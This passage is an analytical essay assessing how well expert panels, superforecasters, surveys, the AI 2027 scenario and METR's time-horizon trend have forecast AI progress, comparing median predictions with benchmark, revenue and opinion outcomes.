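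The Institute also compared the forecasters with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not outperform either. The Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly. The median of the group's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not outperform trend extrapolation.

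### The LEAP panel

The Institute now runs a standing panel called LEAP, which it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). LEAP surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Most of the questions have not yet resolved, but progress has already overtaken at least one forecast.

In November and December 2025, the Institute asked what accuracy the best model would reach in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Because the best score counts, the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher.

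A reader of that report commented that the test set had only 15 problems, which makes the miss look less dramatic. At the time of the survey, the best four models had each solved one problem, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. A record score also usually overstates the model's ability, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. The forecasters should have allowed for this, but an error of three problems is weak evidence that they misjudged the models' abilities.

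The panel's forecast of time horizons gives a clearer test. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This put the record above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

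A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's older estimate of the trend. The experts' median therefore looks like an extrapolation of that slower trend. If the panel had assumed that the 80% horizon would double every four months, it would have forecast about 6.4 hours. Release lag also partly explains the median. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview when the survey opened, so the panellists could know about the model that set the new record, but not how METR would score it.

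The experts apparently also expected progress to slow down. The Institute asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, and their median answer was 2030. If progress continued at the rate implied by their forecast for 2026, a model would get there in autumn 2027. (Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, since different people can be in the middle each time.) The superforecasters' median was 2028, so on this question they expected faster progress than the experts did, the reverse of the pattern in 2022.

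LEAP has also asked when AI will outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares models' accuracy with that of superforecasters in 2024. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In 2026 the Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably matched the superforecasters, though it did not claim they were ahead.

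Good Judgment, which sells the work of superforecasters, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It argues that the benchmark has a basic flaw that a planned new round with human forecasters would not fix. It adds that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its own work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also points out that professional forecasters had been beating AI systems by a wide margin in Metaculus' quarterly competitions.

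*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reported that ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual AI system. The competition uses different questions from ForecastBench and can't settle LEAP's forecast, but it supports the view that AI is close to the level the median superforecaster expected it to pass in 2028.

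Mathematics may provide a bigger surprise. In its early surveys, the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If OpenAI's disputed Navier–Stokes proof holds up, AI will have helped solve one in 2026. That would be consistent with the 60% forecast, but it would support the panellists who gave a high probability to success within a few years.

Some LEAP questions are also poor tests because they ask about opinions. Where no objective measure exists, the Institute may ask what share of the panel will later agree that something has happened. A forecast of that share is not a probability of the event. The Institute corrected its first report after readers pointed out that it had confused the two, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons avoid this problem because they resolve on published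 scores.

### Why panels forecast too little

One explanation is anchoring, which means starting from a number in front of you and adjusting too little. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters saw a score of 6.9% on MATH and predicted 12.7%. In late 2025 the best models had solved about 7% of the LiveCodeBench Pro set, and the median expert predicted 14%. In April 2026 the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts predicted 3.4 hours. Each median forecast was roughly double the value at the time, though there is no obvious reason for these quantities to grow at the same rate. A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the persuasion tournament, commenting on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, suspected that Hypermind had made anchoring worse by displaying current scores.

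However, anchoring does not explain the errors outside AI. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. People who anchored on the existing level would have done far better. Across the tournament's 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat the algorithm that predicted no change, which is the extreme form of anchoring. Staying close to the current value is sensible for most subjects, but it fails for a new benchmark in a fast-moving field.

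The history of MATH better fits another explanation, that forecasters give too little weight to new methods. In 2021 researchers had tried only a few models on the benchmark, and none of those attempts had the model write out its reasoning or took the most common of many answers, two techniques that later helped a great deal. A low score from a handful of attempts is weak evidence of what a better method could achieve. One commenter on Steinhardt's first report cited LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. He thought a forecaster in 2021 should have given more than a 5% chance even to a score of 80% on MATH.

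Steinhardt's notes on his own forecast show how the error can arise even when a forecaster thinks about methods. Before the second round he listed several ways in which MATH scores might improve and assumed that only some would work out, but most did. He also forgot that future models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. His forecast was still close, partly because he wrongly assumed that the next record-holder would build on everything Minerva had done, when it was fine-tuned on far less mathematical text than Minerva. Only one team has to combine the right ideas to set a record, so a forecaster who judges each idea separately can easily underestimate the best result.

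The remaining explanation, that panellists don't know the field, is only partly right. It accounts for some of the difference between groups, since the experts on average gave the four AI outcomes in the persuasion tournament two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the experts' probabilities were low too, and Steinhardt, whose group created MATH, had been surprised by a forecast that proved far too cautious. In early 2026 a researcher at METR, whose staff are among the people most familiar with the subject, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that month-old forecasts of software engineering skills already felt "much too conservative".

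Panels may also miss some of the most useful knowledge, because honesty leads the best-informed people to withdraw from the questions where they could help most. The participant who suspected anchoring withdrew from the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public.

### Whether panels have improved

Each project has asked different questions, so it is hard to say whether panels have become more accurate since 2021. None of the LEAP forecasts has missed by as much as the first forecast for MATH, but two of them are for 2026 and are not yet final. Superforecasters have moved closer to experts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8. Experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. Both groups revised upward, as past errors would suggest,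 but nobody can score the ratings until 2040.

A sceptic can reply that the record exaggerates the errors. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that current models do badly, and organisers choose benchmarks with room for improvement. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond any model. A score of 6.9% can rise by 93 points but fall by only 7, so any large surprise has to be upward. People also remember striking failures more easily than accurate forecasts. The Institute's averages of 9.7% and 24.6% cover four outcomes that it singled out, and few accounts of Steinhardt's contest dwell on the video benchmark, where the forecast was off by 2.3 points. Forecasters have also done well as a group. The median predictions in AI Digest's survey for 2025 mostly came close, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

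These results don't show that people underestimate AI in general, since the forecasters overestimated its robustness to altered images. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the underestimates for MATH and MMLU. The forecasters knew which benchmarks they were predicting and that current scores were low, with most of the possible range above them. They could also give wide distributions, although Hypermind's software limited the width. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that without this limit his range might have included the MMLU result, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

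The sceptic's case is stronger for the LEAP forecasts. A forecast of a record score can be proved too low as soon as a model beats it, but it cannot be proved too high until the deadline passes. The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and the 80% time horizon run until 31 December 2026, so counting misses before then will make the panel look more cautious than it is. Steinhardt's first two rounds do not have this bias because their deadlines have passed, and neither do the tournament's questions about scores on MATH and MMLU in 2024. The tournament's Olympiad question does have it, because it asked for the year in which AI would win gold and so could resolve early only if AI won early.

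## Forecasts made at the start of 2025 for the end of the year

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey with eleven questions about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The deadlines for these forecasts have all passed, unlike those for LEAP's newest forecasts. Five questions were about benchmark scores, four about the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models, one about revenue and one about public opinion. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025).

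These respondents had little in common with the superforecasters on the earlier panels. AI Digest found them mainly through X and its own newsletter. In Epoch AI's analysis of the results, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If people who expect rapid progress tend to overestimate it, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

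About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a score of 24% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%. Anyone who had already answered was working from an obsolete starting point. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 participants who forecast before the announcement and 275 who did so after it. (The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*.)

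### Benchmark scores

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real Python software | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | no new score | 62% | 82% |
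| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | no new score | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, so a model that beats that solution scores above 1. Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. They were far more accurate than the forecasts Steinhardt's forecasters made on MATH, and they did not generally tend to be too high.

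The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck, however. People who answered before o3 was announced gave a median below o3's score of 24%, so o3 had already beaten their year-end forecast before 2025 began. Epoch AI puts the early median about 30 points below the eventual result and the later one about 10 points above it. Combining the early group with the larger later group happened to give 40%. The scores for the start and end of the year also come from different testers. OpenAI measured o3's 24% itself, while Epoch AI measured the year-end result. In Epoch AI's tests, o3 never scored above 18.7%.

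Epoch AI's reviewer had expected a FrontierMath score above 50% and thought even 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that solved both groups would score about 75%. But problems don't rank in the same order of difficulty for models as for people, partly because models can guess some answers from an informal argument without a proof.

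On Cybench, much of the error may have come from the survey itself. AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent predicted a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, halving the error. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing, and their reasons suggest two further causes. Some focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would invite scrutiny.

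For SWE-bench Verified, respondents gave reasons that Epoch AI still considers broadly right: coding problems suit reasoning models, companies work hard to do well on this benchmark, and scores usually climb fast once past the middle of the range. Even so, the record stalled at about 81%. The forecast may have been too high partly because o3's 71.7% was a misleading starting point. AI Digest says that o3 had five attempts at each problem, while the survey counted only single attempts, and on that rule the record in December 2024 was 62%. The forecast of 88% was also harder to reach than it looked, because it required one model to solve more of the problems than all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark by early 2026 had solved between them (87%).

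Errors of a few points on the other two benchmarks mean little. The RE-Bench outcome comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. The recorded OSWorld outcome rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis.

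Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each quantity. On the five benchmarks, about 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, ranging from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The closeness to 80% is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because the nearly 700 intervals covered only five outcomes and most respondents gave no usable interval.

### Revenue, public concern and risk levels

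The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The median respondent expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue multiplied by twelve) to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

Old data explain part of the shortfall. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the four-month-old number may account for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8 times in a single year, when many respondents had extrapolated growth of two or three times. Some may also have mistaken annualized revenue for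 the year's total, but that can't explain much, because anyone who multiplied the survey's figure by a growth rate would have reached the same forecast either way.

Forecasters overestimated how much public concern would rise. Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, and in late 2024 fewer than 0.5% named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. Some forecasters had expected job losses and safety worries to push the figure above 5%. The question is a narrow test of what people think about AI, since someone can worry about it a lot and still name inflation.

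The four remaining questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecast was a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance of the same for model autonomy, and both happened. The median forecast was 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which also happened. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so that question could not be resolved.

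Forecasts like these are often scored by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The three resolved forecasts averaged 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. With only three questions, a single different outcome would have reversed that result, and the weapons question was a close call. AI Digest had expected to declare it ambiguous because OpenAI's new framework defined the category differently. The graders later resolved it as a yes, and Epoch AI's reviewer thinks GPT-5.2 met the original definition. The ratings are also OpenAI's own judgments about its products, so respondents had to forecast the company's decisions as well as its technology.

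Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark forecasts did better partly because respondents had better data. A benchmark has a public history of scores on a fixed scale, while the public learns about private companies' revenue from scattered press reports. Most respondents also knew AI better than they knew sales or public opinion.

The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of forecast is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers, because a percentage score cannot rise above 100 while revenue has no upper limit. Respondents expected models to fail 38% of the Cybench tasks, and the best model failed 18%, so the forecast was off by a factor of about two, much like the revenue forecast. The errors about the wider world also had no common direction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast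 as people with long timelines predict. Revenue was double what an unusually bullish group forecast, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about usefulness.

### Why short and long timelines scored about equally

People who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059 (higher is better). Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the two averages about 39% of the time.

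The group with short timelines did predict higher scores than the other group, on FrontierMath for example. But some outcomes were above the median forecast and others below it, so being more bullish helped on some questions and hurt on others. The AI Futures Project's staff, who mostly have short timelines, did especially well on Cybench, where progress beat the median forecast. Jonas Vollmer, its highest-ranked forecaster, had his worst result on SWE-bench Verified, where he predicted too high a score.

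A year of benchmark scores also does little to settle when human-level AI will arrive. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects it within years, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what a high score implies. Someone can correctly predict that a model will score 80% on a coding test and still believe that automating a programmer's whole job is a long way off.

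### Other forecasters' records

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster now at METR, came third in the survey. She registered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced. In her review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she says her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on revenue, for which she predicted $17 billion. Even with these errors, she was more accurate overall than most respondents.

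In January 2026 Cotra made new forecasts. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between about 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Within two months of her January forecasts, Cotra had raised her guess to more than 100 hours, over twice the top of her original range (Planned Obsolescence, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, 2026).

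She also described ten tasks, an easier and a harder one in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each harder one, so she expected it to do roughly four easier tasks and one harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of 13 August. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple story game good enough to sell. It had done one harder task, writing a publishable mathematics paper, "in spirit", since the results were good enough but the writing might not be. No AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests.

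Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. Her August count supports this, since it was already close to what she had expected for December. But like the early results for LEAP, her count can show only forecasts that were too low. She also relied heavily on two AI models to help grade, and she acknowledges that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too.

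Public predictions made outside surveys look much worse. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged a dozen predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated progress. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. One person on X predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. A developer gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, though one miss at 60% is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. The sceptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks.

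Taylor points out that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make predictions that get noticed. Her sample therefore reflects which forecasts circulate more than what informed people believe. Someone who judged AI forecasting by the boldest claims on social media would think it far less reliable than the survey was.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the industry, has a longer record. Every edition since 2018 has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, which the report grades a year later. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 of its 69 graded predictions as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. Of the ten predictions in the 2025 edition, two were hits, a lower share than usual, and five more were partly right.

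Those percentages are hard to interpret because the predictions carry no probabilities. A hit rate of 48% is excellent if each prediction was thought to have a 50% chance, but poor if each was thought to have an 80% chance. A forecaster can also reach any hit rate by choosing safer or bolder claims. The pattern of misses is more informative. In editions up to 2024, predictions about what companies would do with AI scored 75% and those about research scored 63%, but those about geopolitics and investment scored only 38% each, with four predictions in each of those two fields. Many misses were right about the direction and wrong about the date. For instance, a 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year was too early.

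### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed forecast of the year in *AI 2027*, published on 3 April. In their scenario, a fictional company automates its own programming and then builds superintelligence, all within 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, so a delay of a year or two would be consistent with their views.

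One of the first dated predictions was clearly wrong. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1. By December the best score had reached 80.9%, which was still below the forecast for the summer.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) compared the whole scenario with events. For each of 15 numerical predictions, it estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. It grouped the predictions into categories such as revenue and computing power. The average across categories was between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the type of average, which the paper summarises as roughly 65%.

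At that pace, the events that the scenario fits into the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would take about 51 months, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the end of the scenario further, to mid-2030.

The result depends on several choices. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The forecasters used a method that gives a lower score because they consider computing power less central to tracking progress. They scored time horizons at 0.66 against the forecast they had shown readers, which contained an error, and at 1.04 against the corrected forecast. AI's effect on the speed of software research seemed to grow slowly, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the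 story. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

The people who wrote the scenario also graded its predictions. They published a spreadsheet of their predictions and verdicts, so outsiders can dispute individual grades, but they decided which predictions to count and how to weight them. AI Digest's survey is not fully independent of them either. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, chose the survey's scoring method and decided how its questions resolved while his colleagues competed in it, though he kept his own name off the leaderboard.

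Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's second assessment, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reported in August 2026 that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They had removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. This change accounts for an unknown part of the improvement since the first assessment. They acknowledged that their largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, which had not increased in the survey they track. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and they saw no sign that this had happened.

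By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought that AI was speeding up AI progress more than the scenario had predicted. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* combines METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before with METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Together these imply that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later. All of them now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's entire human research staff in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029.

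This is a large change to base on one investigation, and "five months ahead" is not comparable with the earlier grades because it concerns one quantity at one company, while they averaged many across the industry. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, still puts the chance of such a system in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks many people who changed their minds in November were correcting for not having taken the companies' earlier statements seriously. Naam, by contrast, extends his criticism of METR's chart to *AI 2027*, adds data from Google to OpenAI's, and argues that the gap between such forecasts and real work is growing.

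The update still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new edition of the survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds uplift, or how much faster people work with AI's help. No question that depends on the state of the world on 31 December has resolved yet, but some answers are becoming clearer.

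Revenue may well beat expectations again. Cotra forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December 2026. Zvi's *AI #190* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The other two would need only $43 billion between them to reach her figure, roughly twice OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. Her forecast for general capability may be close. She predicted a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI's trend line was already at about 168 in mid-November.

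Uplift will be hard to grade because the estimates are so far apart. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their coding by a factor of about 4 on average. A METR study found a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR believes this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

Another survey question is how quickly METR's time horizons are doubling. The prediction market Manifold poses the same question in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* In March 2026, traders there gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under four months and only 5% to one over seven. The answer may depend on METR's new tasks as much as on the models. Under the market's rules, results from an updated set of tasks count only if the set is a clear successor, with comparable difficulty for tasks of the same length. Whoever resolves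 the question will first have to decide whether the longer, more open-ended tasks in METR's November update meet that standard.

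## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Another way to forecast, without a panel, is to extrapolate from past results, a method that the forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat. The best-known trend in AI is METR's trend in time horizons, the measure that underlies one of LEAP's questions and part of *AI 2027*. METR published the trend in March 2025 and has kept measuring new models, so we can check how well it would have predicted their results.

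### How METR gets from test results to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases its measure on 170 tasks. The shortest 66, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person one to 30 seconds. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning problems from RE-Bench count as eight hours each.

To measure task length, METR timed skilled professionals on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

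Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% horizon is h, because the bracket is zero when t equals h and σ(0) is one half. If β is 1, the odds of success are h divided by t. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon then has 4 to 1 odds of success (80%) on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 odds (20%) on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. In the actual data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

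The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line here means a constant doubling time. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, and the fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones will raise every model's horizon. Because the models share this error, it moves the whole line up but leaves its slope much the same. This partly answers a complaint in *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post, that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously better. The post also argues that the measurements are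 too noisy to show a trend over a few months. Shared error is a weaker reply to that argument, because the slope over a few months depends on only two or three models.

The horizon also depends on whose times are used to measure the length of tasks. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code, and AI models did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. A horizon of one hour by contractors' times would be 3 to 12 minutes by maintainers' times. The doubling time would not change if the ratio were the same for short and long tasks.

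### Testing the seven-month trend

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Extending the published trend from there would have given a forecast of 60 × 2^(d/207) minutes after d days. The next table compares this forecast with METR's measurements of three later models. It also includes a forecast with a four-month doubling time, because Kwa and colleagues had noticed signs of a faster pace since 2024.

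| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast, doubling every 207 days | Forecast, doubling every 4 months | Measured horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 1 h 44 min | 2 h 33 min | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 2 h 30 min | 4 h 44 min | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 3 h 11 min | 7 h 10 min | 11 h 59 min (about 5 to 66 h) |

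Forecasts based on a seven-month doubling time were too low by a factor of about two for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and almost four for Opus 4.6. On that trend, a model as good as Opus 4.6 would have arrived in March 2027, thirteen months later than it did. Even a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of the published interval, gives only 4 hours and 14 minutes for Opus 4.6. The interval accounted for noise in the measurements but not for a change in the growth rate, which Kwa and colleagues had named as one of their main uncertainties.

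The four-month forecasts are also too low, but all three are within METR's intervals. Still, a sensible reader in March 2025 might reasonably have chosen the seven-month rate, which was based on six years of data. The four-month rate was based on a handful of models, and Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in it. Forecasters must choose between a long record and a few recent points, and in this case the recent points gave better forecasts.

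Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and a forecast starting from 106 minutes would have fallen within all three intervals. This is a weak defense of the seven-month trend, however, because if METR's tasks understated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability, they probably understated the later models' ability too.

The result of the test also depends on when someone ran it. On METR's original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The forecast for GPT-5 would have been 1 hour and 37 minutes, which is slightly too low but well inside the interval. METR described its measurements during 2025 as consistent with the historical trend. Then, in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and measured 14 models again. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since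 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

The new tasks therefore account for some of the apparent acceleration, but not all of it, because Opus 4.5 had already reached 4 hours and 49 minutes on the original tasks, about twice what the seven-month trend gives. In a note by METR (2026), one of the 2025 paper's main authors estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete grew about sixfold in the nine months after publication, compared with a factor of 2.4 for a seven-month doubling time. The author also warned that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are.

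### How errors grow with the length of a forecast

Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling times of 89 days, four months and seven months give these horizons:

| Time ahead | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50 hours | 34 hours | 22 hours | 2.3 |
| 12 months | 206 hours | 96 hours | 39 hours | 5.2 |
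| 24 months | about 3,500 hours | about 770 hours | about 130 hours | 27 |

After two years, the forecasts range from about three weeks to 21 months of full-time work. If two forecasters start from the same horizon and use doubling times T₁ and T₂, the ratio between their forecasts after time d is 2^(d/T₁ − d/T₂). Doubling the length of the forecast squares this ratio, so a ratio of 5.2 becomes 27.

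An error in the starting horizon, unlike an error in the growth rate, changes every forecast by the same factor. If the true horizon in February was 6 hours instead of 12, every number in the table is twice as high as it should be. Forecasts that assume doubling times of 89 days and seven months differ by a factor of two after five months, and forecasts that assume four and seven months do so after about nine. Measuring the current model well is therefore more useful for a forecast of a few months, and knowing the growth rate is more useful for a forecast of a year or more.

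Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, a model would reach one month in January 2027 if horizons double every 89 days, in May 2027 if they double every four months, and in spring 2028 if they double every seven. Even the slowest rate gives a date about a year earlier than their central estimate, because the starting point is higher.

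Nobody knows which rate will hold. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can quickly raise that share from 1% to 10%, but it can't raise it tenfold again without using its whole budget. Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act as agents, and eventually AI doing AI research, were more likely to speed up the trend.

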